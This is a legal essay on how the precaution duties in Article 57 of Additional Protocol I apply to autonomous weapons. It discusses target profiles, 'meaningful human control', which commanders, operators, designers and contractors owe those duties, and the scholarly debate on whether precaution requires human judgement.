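# Human control of autonomous weapons and the legal duty of precaution: what commanders, operators and designers must do

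## Autonomous weapons, the rule of precaution and human control

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Landmines are an old example. Newer ones range from naval guns that shoot down missiles to small aircraft that circle over an area until their sensors detect a target. All of them fall under international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how states and armed groups may fight and obliges attackers to take precautions to spare civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets out this duty most fully.

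In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute noted that states had not agreed on a definition of these weapons, though views differ less than this suggests. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) that the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting international humanitarian law, give almost identical descriptions of the core idea, which is that the weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention. Diplomats in Geneva, where a Group of Governmental Experts has discussed the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system". Boulanin and colleagues omit "lethal" because whether a weapon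 kills depends on how people use it.

### From activation to strike

A person activates an autonomous weapon by switching it on, launching it or laying it in the ground, after which it needs no further human act to select and strike a target. Its sensors measure physical features of its surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. Software, or a fuse in the simplest devices, compares the readings with a target profile, which is a stored pattern of sensor readings, and the weapon applies force when they match. A profile might combine the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle with its speed and direction of travel.

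Much of the legal argument in the ICRC's position paper of October 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, depends on the target profile being general. The profile describes a kind of target rather than a particular tank or launcher, and anything that produces matching sensor readings will set off the weapon. This does not require artificial intelligence, though some systems use it. The ICRC also objects to describing such a weapon as making a "decision", because a human always decides to launch it and to carry out the attack.

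A close-in weapon system, such as the Phalanx gun on warships, is a last defence against missiles. Its radar tracks fast objects that approach the ship, and in automatic mode the gun fires at whatever fits the target profile. Active protection systems similarly defend armoured vehicles against rockets and anti-tank missiles. Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, protect places on land from rockets and shells. A loitering munition is an aircraft with a warhead that searches an area for some time and then dives onto a target. Some types wait for an operator to choose the target, and only those that can attack without that choice are autonomous weapons. Mines are the crudest case, because the whole target profile of a simple pressure mine is a weight, so a child or a farmer can set it off as well as a soldier.

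Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons within tight limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars, warships and similar objects, in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons do not move, and an operator watches almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the exception, and the harm they did led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC sees these limits loosening as militaries develop swarms, use artificial intelligence in targeting and widen the range of targets.

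A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that recommends targets or actions to a person and does not itself strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey that helps distinguish such systems from autonomous weapons. If a program suggests several targets and a person picks one, or if it picks a target and must wait for a person's approval, a person must still act before the strike. If the program strikes unless a supervisor calls it off, or strikes with nobody watching, the weapon is autonomous. Autonomy in other functions does not make a weapon autonomous, so a drone that steers itself, or a missile that locks on to a target its user has already chosen, falls outside the definition.

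### Distinction and proportionality

Article 57 builds on two older principles. The first is distinction, which Queguiner calls the basic rule. Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against the latter. The second is proportionality, which forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that are excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

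Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a warship generally qualifies by nature. The ICRC's examples of objects that qualify by location, purpose or use are a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and a hotel that temporarily houses troops. The hotel becomes a civilian object again when the troops leave. The status of people also changes, and faster. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier gains it on surrendering or on being too badly wounded to fight.

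### Article 57, paragraph by paragraph

Most of Article 57 concerns "attacks", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Firing a ship's gun at an incoming missile is therefore an attack, even though its purpose is defensive. Lawyers disagree about how the term applies to a weapon that may strike several times, hours after its activation. The whole operation could count as one attack, or each strike could count separately, and an attack could begin at activation or when something triggers the sensors. The ICRC argues that each engagement of a particular person or object is a separate attack, and that it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human must act and so the last at which a human can be sure of making the legal assessment. It finds a parallel in the 1996 rules on mines, under which several duties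 usually tied to attacks arise when someone lays the mine. This is a good argument, but states have not settled the matter.

Article 57(1) requires the parties to take constant care in military operations to spare the civilian population, civilians and civilian objects. "Military operations" is a wider term than "attacks", so the duty applies even before anyone plans an attack. Whom the duty binds, and whether that includes designers, is a separate question.

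Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone who plans an attack or decides on it must do everything feasible to check that its targets are military objectives, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection, such as a hospital. The person who activates an autonomous weapon has no particular object to inspect, but can check the target profile and what else in the area might match it. The ICRC contrasts two profiles. One uses the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The other describes utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and it could also match trucks of the same shape in which civilians are fleeing.

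**Choosing means and methods, Article 57(2)(a)(ii).** The same people must take all feasible precautions in choosing the weapon and how to use it, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Choosing an autonomous weapon over another kind is a choice of means. So is choosing a model that an operator can switch off in flight, or deciding to run it for ten minutes instead of ten hours.

**Refraining from disproportionate attacks, Article 57(2)(a)(iii).** Those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch it if they should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This restates the principle of proportionality as a duty on those people. With an autonomous weapon, both the harm and the advantage depend on facts that are not yet settled at activation: what the weapon will hit and who will be nearby.

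Article 57(2)(b) obliges attackers to call off an attack, or suspend it, once it becomes apparent that its target has special protection or is not a military objective, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If an attack begins when the weapon is activated, as the ICRC holds, this duty lasts as long as the weapon is active. People can do little to fulfil it if they cannot monitor the attack or recall the weapon. The ICRC concludes that designers must build in a way to monitor and deactivate the weapon or, failing that, a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

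Under Article 57(2)(c), attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit. The need for surprise is a common reason for not giving one. Autonomous weapons make warning harder in practice because the user may not know which civilians to warn.

When several military objectives would yield a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. A user who lets the weapon select the target can make this comparison only beforehand, by setting the target profile and the boundaries of the search area.

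Article 57(4) requires each party to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Under Article 57(5), nothing in the article may be read as permission to attack civilians.

Much of this duty depends on the word "feasible", which the Protocol does not define. Later treaties on mines and incendiary weapons provide the usual definition, under which feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Time pressure, danger to the attacker's own troops and the quality of the available intelligence can all affect what is feasible. A commander who used the information reasonably available at the time of the decision has not broken the rule merely because the attack went wrong. Feasibility does not qualify every duty,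 however. The ICRC (2020) stressed in a February submission that the ban on disproportionate attacks is absolute, and an attacker cannot plead that compliance was impracticable. Feasible precautions are also mandatory, though the ICRC complained in its 2024 report on contemporary conflicts that some states treat the duty "more as a policy option than a legal obligation".

### Treaty and custom

According to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it; Israel, India and Türkiye did not sign. Several states outside the treaty have large, technically advanced armed forces. The Protocol also applies only to international armed conflicts, essentially wars between states. A companion treaty, Additional Protocol II, covers civil wars, but Henckaerts's *Study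 on customary international humanitarian law* describes its rules on the conduct of hostilities as rudimentary. Protocol II forbids attacks on civilians but contains nothing like Article 57.

Customary law fills both gaps. It arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, and it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Precautions in Attack*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of state practice, concluded that the duties to take constant care and all feasible precautions are customary law in both international and civil wars. They trace the idea to a 1907 Hague convention, which required a naval commander who had to fire at once on military targets in an undefended port to take "all due measures" to limit the harm to the town. They add that no state has made a reservation to Article 57(1). In the ICRC's view,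 the customary rules bind armed groups as well as states.

How closely customary law follows the treaty is less certain. A speaker from the Israel Defense Forces, giving a personal view at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), accepted that custom requires certain precautions in attack but reported disagreement over the exact scope and phrasing of the rule. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once the error is apparent, whereas the customary rule, Rule 19 in Henckaerts's list, obliges each party to "do everything feasible" to cancel or suspend it. A state outside the treaty whose weapon cannot be recalled could therefore argue that cancelling the attack was not feasible. The treaty text supports that argument less readily, and the state would still have to explain why it chose that weapon. The general duty is as good as settled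 for every state, but its details are firmer for the 175 states bound by the treaty.

### "Meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control", which has dominated the public debate, appears in neither Article 57 nor the customary rules. It came from Article 36, a British campaigning organisation named after the Protocol's article on the legal review of new weapons. The organisation's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a reply to the British government. In March of that year a minister had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". That assurance was hard to reconcile with a Ministry of Defence doctrine note from two years earlier, which described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal if the controlling system could properly assess the requirements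 of the law.

Article 36 objected that "human control" by itself means very little, because a person always sets some parameters of the mission. It called for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but Article 36 argued that control stops being meaningful when a weapon goes on to make further attacks that each need fresh consideration. It proposed this standard for a new treaty and conceded that existing rules did not explicitly require it.

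The phrase spread partly because it became less precise. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people were repeating it without the words "over individual attacks", so it could equally mean control over the weapon system or over its critical functions. Human Rights Watch (2016) used it to define the weapons themselves, as those that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini call the phrase little more than an empty box and credit its success to its "constructive ambiguity".

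Governments describe the human role in different terms. A 2012 Pentagon directive used "appropriate levels of human judgment". Seventy states, in a joint statement at the United Nations in 2022, wrote of "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". The Geneva expert group adopted "type and degree of human–machine interaction", which commits states to little. "Control" suggests a continuing hold over the weapon, while a careful decision before launch may satisfy "judgment". These differences reflect an unresolved question about whether the law requires a human judgement in each attack or only lawful results.

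### What, when and where

The practical difficulty is the same whichever of these phrases is used. According to the ICRC, the users of an autonomous weapon do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, precisely when and where it will happen, or who else it will affect. Boulanin and colleagues say more cautiously that users "will not necessarily know" these things. The caution is right, because how much users know varies greatly from one weapon to another. An officer who switches on a ship's gun in open water cannot say which missile will come or when, but knows that the gun will fire close to the ship and that hardly anything except a missile will fit the target profile. A user who sends a loitering munition over a town may not know what it will strike, when, or on which street. A mine may explode at an unpredictable time, even decades after it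 is laid.

The legal position may change in the interval. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while it is used this way, but its shape stays the same before and after. A soldier who bends down may be laying a weapon aside to surrender or getting ready to fire it, and both movements can produce similar sensor readings. The enemy also has good reason to jam or deceive the sensors.

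According to the ICRC, a user who cannot assess the actual strike must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful. This judgment must cover anything that might trigger a strike, the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and any reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only with strict limits on the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. It acknowledges that states disagree about which of these limits existing law already requires and which would need a new treaty.

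## Identifying who is bound by the duty of care

The person who activates an autonomous weapon relies on choices that others made earlier. Suppose an army sends loitering munitions to look for an enemy's mobile air-defence radars. Engineers at a company wrote the target profile, an officer on the planning staff drew the search area, a commander approved the mission, and an operator launched the munitions and can recall them while the radio link holds. They all affect the risk to civilians, but Article 57 treats them differently and may not apply to some of them. A person's duties depend mostly on what that person can decide or stop, and on whether an attack is contemplated at the time.

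### The addressees in the text

Article 57(1) requires that "constant care shall be taken" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations, but it does not specify who must take it. The matching customary rule is also in the passive voice, as Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) point out in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. The ICRC places this duty on the parties to the conflict, meaning the states or armed groups that are fighting. But a party can act only through people, and the text leaves open which of those people, if any, also owe the duty themselves.

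Article 57(2)(a) places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Bruun and colleagues gathered 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022, and the experts cited this provision more often than any other to show that some duties fall expressly on human beings. The phrase applies only when there is an attack, and only to people who take part in planning it or deciding upon it, so it does not obviously cover a soldier who only carries out somebody else's decision.

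Article 57(2)(b) again uses the passive, stating that an unlawful attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" without naming who must do so. The drafters had named those who plan or decide on an attack a few lines earlier but did not repeat the phrase here. The natural inference is that the duty to cancel extends to anyone in a position to stop the attack, including an operator who had no part in planning it. The duties to warn civilians and to choose the least dangerous of several similar targets also do not specify who must carry them out.

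The Geneva expert group agreed in 2019 that international humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines. Software that blocks a strike near a hospital may help a person comply with the duty of care, but the person is still bound by it.

### What Switzerland and the United Kingdom declared

The delegates who negotiated the Protocol disagreed sharply about what Article 57 required of commanders. Gaudreau (2003), in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*, traces part of the worry to criminal law, because breaking the article can amount to a grave breach and some delegations thought that people facing prosecution deserved more exact wording. Thirteen states later attached declarations about commanders' decisions. Most concern the information a commander may rely on, and only Switzerland set a minimum rank.

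Switzerland feared that Article 57 would burden junior officers with responsibilities that normally belong to senior ones, so when it ratified the Protocol in 1982 it declared that Article 57(2) bound nobody below the level of "battalion or group commanders". A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers. A captain commanding one of its companies would therefore have had no duty under this paragraph to verify a target, however much freedom the captain had in attacking it.

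Gaudreau feared that the reservation considerably reduced the range of people the article was meant to cover. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol supports this criticism, noting that a very large majority of delegations wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat, where even low-ranking officers may have to make very serious decisions about civilians. At least one Swiss commentator, Maurice Aubert, thought the reservation fully justified. No state objected to the reservation. Under the law of treaties, silence counts as acceptance after twelve months, though it does not prove that a reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose.

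Switzerland withdrew the reservation on 17 June 2005, as the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2005) records. The withdrawal matters for autonomous weapons because a small unit can launch a loitering munition without a battalion commander. Without the reservation, there is little support for the view that "those who plan or decide" depends on rank.

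When the United Kingdom ratified the Additional Protocols in January 1998, it said it understood the duty in Article 57(2)(b) to extend only to those with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack" (*Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, 1998). A person must meet both conditions. In the radar example, an operator with a working link and permission to abort meets them. If the enemy jams the link, the operator keeps the authority but loses the practical possibility. A company engineer who could disable the munitions remotely might have the practical possibility without the authority.

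The United Kingdom presented its statement on Article 57(2)(b) as an interpretation, not a reservation. Gaudreau explains that a statement that changes a provision's legal effect is a reservation whatever the state calls it. The British statement is fairly easy to defend as an interpretation, since the provision does not specify who must cancel an attack and it would be odd to oblige a person to do the impossible. The result is awkward when nobody can recall the weapon, because the duty to cancel then binds nobody from launch onwards. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse the lack of a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. On that view, responsibility falls on the people who chose the weapon, who are certainly bound by Article 57(2)(a).

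### Planning and deciding as shared work

Modern armed forces divide the planning of an attack among many people. According to Bruun and colleagues, states in the Geneva expert group and the experts in Stockholm largely agree that several people may therefore share the duty to take feasible precautions. The United States said in 2019 that this duty is implemented through "responsible commands". For example, a commander with authority over the necessary resources might decide whether a precaution such as a warning is feasible, while a lower unit delivers it.

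This account of military work is realistic, but it does not cover checks that everyone believes are someone else's task. In the radar example, the planning officer may assume that the company tested the target profile against civilian radars, and the company may assume that the army will keep the munitions away from airports. Bruun and colleagues ask states to work out what each person must do, and they consider it an open question who "plans and decides" when an autonomous weapon is used.

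The British military manual has a useful test for which individuals are bound. Because the Protocol does not specify the level of responsibility, the manual applies the duty to everyone with "discretion in the way the attack is carried out". Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a doctoral thesis on autonomous weapons, endorses this reading. The test covers the officer who draws the search area and an operator who may shrink that area or choose when to launch. An operator whose orders fix the weapon, place and time has little or no discretion before launch, but may still have to stop the attack later.

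Some official language goes a little further. Another of the British statements of 1998 mentions people responsible for "planning, deciding upon, or executing attacks", and the ICRC uses almost the same formula for those who must decide on precautions. Neither text amends the Protocol, and the British one is mainly about what information decision-makers may use. But both make it harder for an operator to claim that verification is entirely someone else's responsibility.

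The legal scholar William Boothby, whom Hughes quotes, includes among the planners of an automated or autonomous mission the people who program the software, review the available information, and set the search areas, search times and target criteria. Hughes concludes that developers "plan or decide upon an attack" just as commanders, their staff and operators do, although the commander still makes the final decision to launch.

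This conclusion stretches Boothby's list, which describes the preparation of a mission. A specialist who loads the target criteria for tomorrow's flight is preparing an attack in any ordinary sense. It is much harder to say this of an engineer who trained the recognition software five years earlier, with no enemy, place or date in mind. If Article 57 binds that engineer, the better basis is the more general duty of constant care.

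### How far constant care reaches

Jenks and Liivoja (2018), in a post on machine autonomy for the ICRC's law and policy blog, argue that Article 57(1) binds in its own right and covers more than attacks. They rely on the ICRC's commentary, under which "military operations" include any movements, manoeuvres and other activities by armed forces with a view to combat. They also cite an International Law Association study group (2012–2016), which reasoned that the word "shall" makes the provision binding despite its general language. The group described constant care as a continuous obligation to reduce risk and prevent harm, which requires due diligence.

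The practical difference is clearest with machines that carry no weapon. The British army has taken part in a demonstration of driverless resupply vehicles. If such a truck runs over a child on its way to the front, nobody has attacked anyone, so Article 57(2) does not apply. Jenks and Liivoja read Article 57(1) as still applying, and as requiring people to design and use the truck with civilian safety in mind. A military drone should likewise avoid civilian air traffic and should not crash into houses when it loses contact with its operator. The same duty would cover the navigation of an armed drone whose operator still picks every target.

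They add that the duty of constant care might one day favour more autonomy. If driverless vehicles became safer for civilians than remotely piloted ones, a state that owned them might have to use them. It is harder to say whether a state would have to buy or develop them. A reader commenting on the post suggests that states would more readily accept a duty to make good use of what they already have. This seems right, because governments closely guard their procurement decisions.

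On the rival reading, Article 57(1) is a kind of preamble that states the aim, and the later paragraphs contain the actual duties. The article's title, "Precautions in attack", supports this. Hughes comes close to this view by treating constant care as a supplement to the principle of distinction, so that anyone who uses an autonomous weapon in line with that principle also satisfies Article 57(1). Hughes notes that, under a manual on air and missile warfare, an attacker who has carried out the specific precautions counts as having taken care.

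The wording favours the broader scope. Article 57(2) opens with "With respect to attacks", which would be unnecessary if the whole article concerned only attacks. The two readings are also less opposed than they look, because one is partly about when the duty applies and the other about what it demands. The commentary to that same air and missile manual describes constant care as applying in all domains of warfare and at all levels of operations. One can hold that constant care governs every military operation and that the specific precautions make up most of what it requires in an attack.

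The duty of care requires little that is specific in military operations other than attacks. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law from a NATO-affiliated research centre, describes an obligation that applies throughout planning and execution and demands more care as the risk to civilians rises. An officer who programs the route of a supply truck probably already knows that a crowded market calls for more care than an empty road, but the entry does not specify how much care is enough in either place.

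Constant care could also cover more activities without binding more people. The study group wrote of a duty on the parties to the Protocol. The clearest support for binding more individuals comes from the *Tallinn Manual*, an academic restatement of the law on cyber operations. Under it, commanders and all others involved in such operations should remain sensitive to the effects of what they do. The manual is persuasive as guidance on good practice, but it is weak evidence that the law already binds each technician personally, because it is the work of experts and concerns a different kind of operation.

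### Designers and the layers of control

The argument for binding designers starts from how much they decide. Hughes places an autonomous weapon at the centre of four "layers of control", drawn as concentric circles, each of which narrows what the weapon can do:

- Political control belongs to the government or armed group that decides to fight and sets the policies under which it will use such weapons.
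- Procurement control lies with those who review a weapon and approve it for certain uses, subject to conditions.
- Technical control is the work of developers, who decide how the weapon recognises targets and civilians.
- Tactical control belongs to commanders and operators, who choose the targets, period, location and munitions for a mission.

A developer who programs a weapon to look for the barrel, tracks and outline of a tank has defined what counts as a target. Machine learning makes this influence less direct, but developers still choose the type of algorithm and what it may learn. Hughes compares their choices to those of intelligence analysts who set criteria for targeted killings, and cites a study in which the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller judged only five of fourteen American criteria lawful. Choosing which features mark someone or something as an enemy is a judgement with legal consequences,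 whoever makes it.

The layers also keep responsibilities separate. Hughes rejects treating politicians, manufacturers and soldiers as one large, collectively answerable system, because this could shield individual wrongdoers. Each group should apply the rules relevant to its own decisions. Hughes hopes that lawful choices at every layer would make many unlawful actions impossible for the machine, much as a golf cart with satellite positioning can be made to stay on the paths. That is optimistic for a weapon, because an enemy will try to deceive it and the places it must not attack can change overnight.

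The scheme shows well who influences an attack, but it does not by itself show that Article 57 binds all of them, since a person can shape an attack profoundly without planning it or deciding upon it. The argument that the article binds a designer working in peacetime has to rest on the phrase "military operations", and it faces three difficulties. First, the commentary's definition of the phrase refers to activities of the armed forces, which excludes most company engineers unless they act on a state's behalf. Second, developing a weapon is done "with a view to combat" only in a loose sense, because no particular combat is in prospect. Third, under Article 3 of the Protocol, most of its rules apply only from the beginning of a conflict or occupation, though some apply at all times.

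The Protocol regulates weapons development separately, through the legal review under Article 36, and places that duty on the state. This suggests that the drafters did not expect Article 57 to apply to weapon design. The sounder view is that peacetime design is not a military operation, and that a civilian engineer doing this work owes no personal duty under Article 57.

Jenks and Liivoja say that constant care requires armies to have autonomous vehicles designed with civilians in mind, but this need not place a duty on the engineer. A state that will owe constant care in wartime cannot provide it with vehicles that ignore pedestrians, so it must ask for suitable designs in advance. The engineer's duties then come from the state's instructions, the contract and national law. A design defect still matters under Article 57 once a war begins, because the party using the vehicle must take account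 of what it knows, or could reasonably find out, about how the vehicle behaves.

### Hua on weapons that keep learning

If a weapon keeps learning after its release, it is harder to leave its designer out when deciding who owes the duty of care. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, treats constant care as the core duty and the specific precautions as ways of putting it into practice. A learning weapon adapts to what it encounters, so its users may be unable to predict or explain what it does, and even its programmers may have difficulty. The lawyer David Akerson had argued that replacing human input with autonomy infringes the duty of constant care, because the force that owes the duty loses the ability to exercise it.

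Hua replies that the duty exists to spare civilians, and that human control is only one way to do this. If a future system spared more civilians without a person approving each strike, the law should not require approval, and might even require that the system be protected against human override. Hua builds on a test proposed by another lawyer, Alan Schuller, that it must be reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law. Hua adds a standard of "optimal predictability", under which the programming should, where feasible, make compliance as probable as possible. The weapon should also be tested with different operators, because some will trust it too much and others will overrule sound choices that look strange.

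Hua's argument has weak points. Hua imagines a weapon that selects target X, which would cause ten civilian casualties, and a supervisor who switches to target Y because it seems more lawful. As printed, Y causes fewer than ten casualties, which would make the supervisor right. The example works only if Y causes more. Hua also draws on AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human players of the board game Go by playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a final score, but an army often does not learn whom its strike killed, so a weapon would have poor evidence for learning to spare civilians. The ICRC takes nearly the opposite position on learning after activation, warning that a weapon whose functioning changes this way may be indiscriminate by nature because its user cannot understand or predict its effects.

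Hua's article suggests that engineers owe the duty of care but does not say so outright. Hua concludes that human control of learning weapons may be most meaningful during design, testing and verification. If so, the people whose care matters most are those whom the wording of Article 57 covers least. Hua also writes that constant care would require the *weapon* to maximise the probability of compliance. Machines have no legal duties, so this must mean a duty on the people who program the weapon or on the state that uses it, and Hua does not choose between them.

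### Software updates and contractors in wartime

The engineer's position changes when the work takes place during a conflict. Suppose the enemy in the radar example starts mounting its radars on ordinary trucks, and engineers send out a new target profile within a week. The new profile directly serves combat, so if the engineers belong to the armed forces, their work fits the commentary's definition of a military operation, and on the broad reading constant care applies to it. The same is true when they retrain a learning system on battlefield data.

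Article 57(2)(a) also applies when the work is more closely linked to a particular attack. Engineers who adjust the profile for a strike planned for that night, with some discretion over what it will match, are among the people in Boothby's list. They must do what is feasible to check that civilian trucks will not trigger it. An engineer who fixes a fault in the battery software for the whole fleet is not planning an attack, even though the repaired aircraft will later be used in one. Many updates will fall between these cases. A sensible test is whether the engineer knows of a planned attack and can affect what the weapon will strike.

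It is also unclear whether company engineers act for a party to the conflict. Bruun and colleagues use "humans" in their report to mean people who act on behalf of a party or whose conduct is attributable to it, which could include a contractor, but this working definition does not settle any individual's status. The party's own duty is more certain. Its forces decide whether to install the update, and a commander who does not know what the update changed will have difficulty judging the next launch.

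A contractor may also run the weapon. Article 57(2)(a) refers to "those who" plan or decide upon an attack and does not require them to belong to the armed forces, so what contractors do for the party to the conflict should matter more than who employs them. A technician who only repairs the launcher does not plan or decide upon an attack, but a contractor who picks the launch time or the search area has the same discretion as a soldier in that role and, on the better reading, the same duty. Such a contractor may lose a civilian's protection from attack by taking a direct part in the fighting, but this does not remove the duty towards other civilians.

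Stopping an attack can raise a harder problem. A contract may reserve the decision to abort to an officer, while only the contractor watches the screen. Neither person may then have both the authority and the practical possibility that the British reading requires, because the contractor is not authorized to abort and the officer may be out of reach. The party to the conflict created this arrangement and still owes constant care, so it should give the contractor authority to abort or keep an officer within immediate reach.

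### Duties by role

The table covers cases where the Protocol applies and everyone except the peacetime designer acts for a party to the conflict. "Clear" means clear from the text or from wide agreement.

| Role | Decisions controlled | Duty that clearly applies | Duty that is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or armed group fighting the conflict | Whether to use the weapon, under what policy, and who may launch or stop it | Constant care and feasible precautions in attack | Whether constant care covers activities unconnected with an attack, and whether it can require safer autonomous systems |
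| Commander | Approval of the attack, choice of weapon, area, duration | Article 57(2)(a); also 57(2)(b) while able to stop the attack | Whether constant care adds anything to these duties during an attack |
| Planning staff | Search boundaries, timing, target criteria for the mission | Article 57(2)(a), where they have discretion over the attack | Whether supplying information or advice alone counts as planning |
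| Operator | Launch, supervision, recall | Article 57(2)(b), with authority and a practical possibility to stop the attack | Article 57(2)(a), if orders leave no discretion |
| Person who programs or runs an unarmed vehicle | Route, speed, behaviour when contact fails | No personal duty under Article 57(2), as there is no attack | Constant care, and whether it binds the person or only the party |
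| Designer in peacetime | Sensors, training data, general target profiles, means of recall | No personal duty under Article 57; the state owes the legal review | Constant care, and Hughes's view that developers plan or decide upon attacks |
| Engineer who updates software during the conflict | Changes to the target profile or the weapon's behaviour | Article 57(2)(a), if the engineer helps plan a particular attack and has discretion over it | Constant care for general updates, and the position of company staff |
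| Contractor who runs the weapon | Any of the commander's, staff's or operator's decisions that the party hands over | The party's own duties continue | Whether the contractor personally owes the same duties as a soldier in that role |

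## Deciding how much human control precaution requires

Article 57 does not specify whether a commander must verify a target by looking at it, reading an analyst's report or relying on the weapon's sensors. Lawyers who think the article requires human control therefore have to derive that requirement from the duties it imposes, and their critics try to show where the reasoning fails.

### The argument from precaution to human control

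The ICRC has made the fullest version of the argument. It has five steps:

1. Human beings, not machines, must carry out the duties in Article 57.
2. The duties call for judgements about particular circumstances, such as whether a building serves a military purpose today or whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive.
3. Nobody can write these judgements down beforehand as a general rule for a machine to apply to its sensor readings.
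4. A person must therefore make them, at activation at the latest.
5. That is possible only if strict limits on the weapon's use leave little that can change afterwards.

The amount of human control that precaution requires can vary, but it must be enough for the person who activates the weapon to foresee what it may strike and with what effect.

The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, such as measuring a missile's speed, which radar does better than any sailor could. But it holds that people must decide whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's processing is good enough to rely on. In 2019 the Geneva expert group likewise affirmed that "human judgement is essential" if the use of these weapons is to comply with international law, but it did not specify when anyone must exercise that judgement.

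### Whether a person must do the analysis

Article 57(2)(a) binds the commanders who send autonomous weapons into battle. Jensen (2020) accepts this in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, despite rejecting any requirement of human judgement in selecting targets.

The objection is that a person can owe a duty without personally doing the work. In Jensen's view, Article 57 requires an analysis in which someone or something checks that the target is a military objective, estimates the harm to civilians and compares it with the military advantage. If a weapon did this as well as an officer would, a commander who left the analysis to the weapon would comply.

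Commanders already delegate much of this work. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) describe a standard procedure for estimating civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. They see no reason why software could not run it. But the result only determines how senior the approving officer must be. Even if software produces the estimate, that officer still has to decide whether the expected harm is excessive.

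Jensen also relies on disagreement among states. Greece and Germany have said that the law requires a degree of human control over selecting and engaging targets. The United Kingdom thinks that direct human involvement in every detailed action of a weapon may not always be practical or desirable. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system", and that human control was a useful means of applying the law but should not become an end in itself. This disagreement is good evidence that states have not accepted human control as a separate rule, but weaker evidence about the meaning of Article 57, which depends first on its words and purpose.

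The case against a human analyst is most persuasive when it rests on sparing more civilians, as Hua's does. Jensen would hold weapons to the "best application possible" of the law, even if no human could match it. A machine does not tire, panic or take revenge. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that it can also hold its fire until someone shoots at it, because it has no life of its own to protect.

The ICRC replies that the legal categories are hard to translate into numbers. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base for profit keeps protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for the time being, even though both may make the same movements. Some states treat a white flag as an offer to surrender and others as a request to talk. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, adds that a system that learns proportionality from examples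 needs precise labels for them, but the law is arguably vague by design, so that commanders can use their judgement and defend it later. Jensen accepts that there may be such technological and conceptual limits but denies that they amount to a legal bar.

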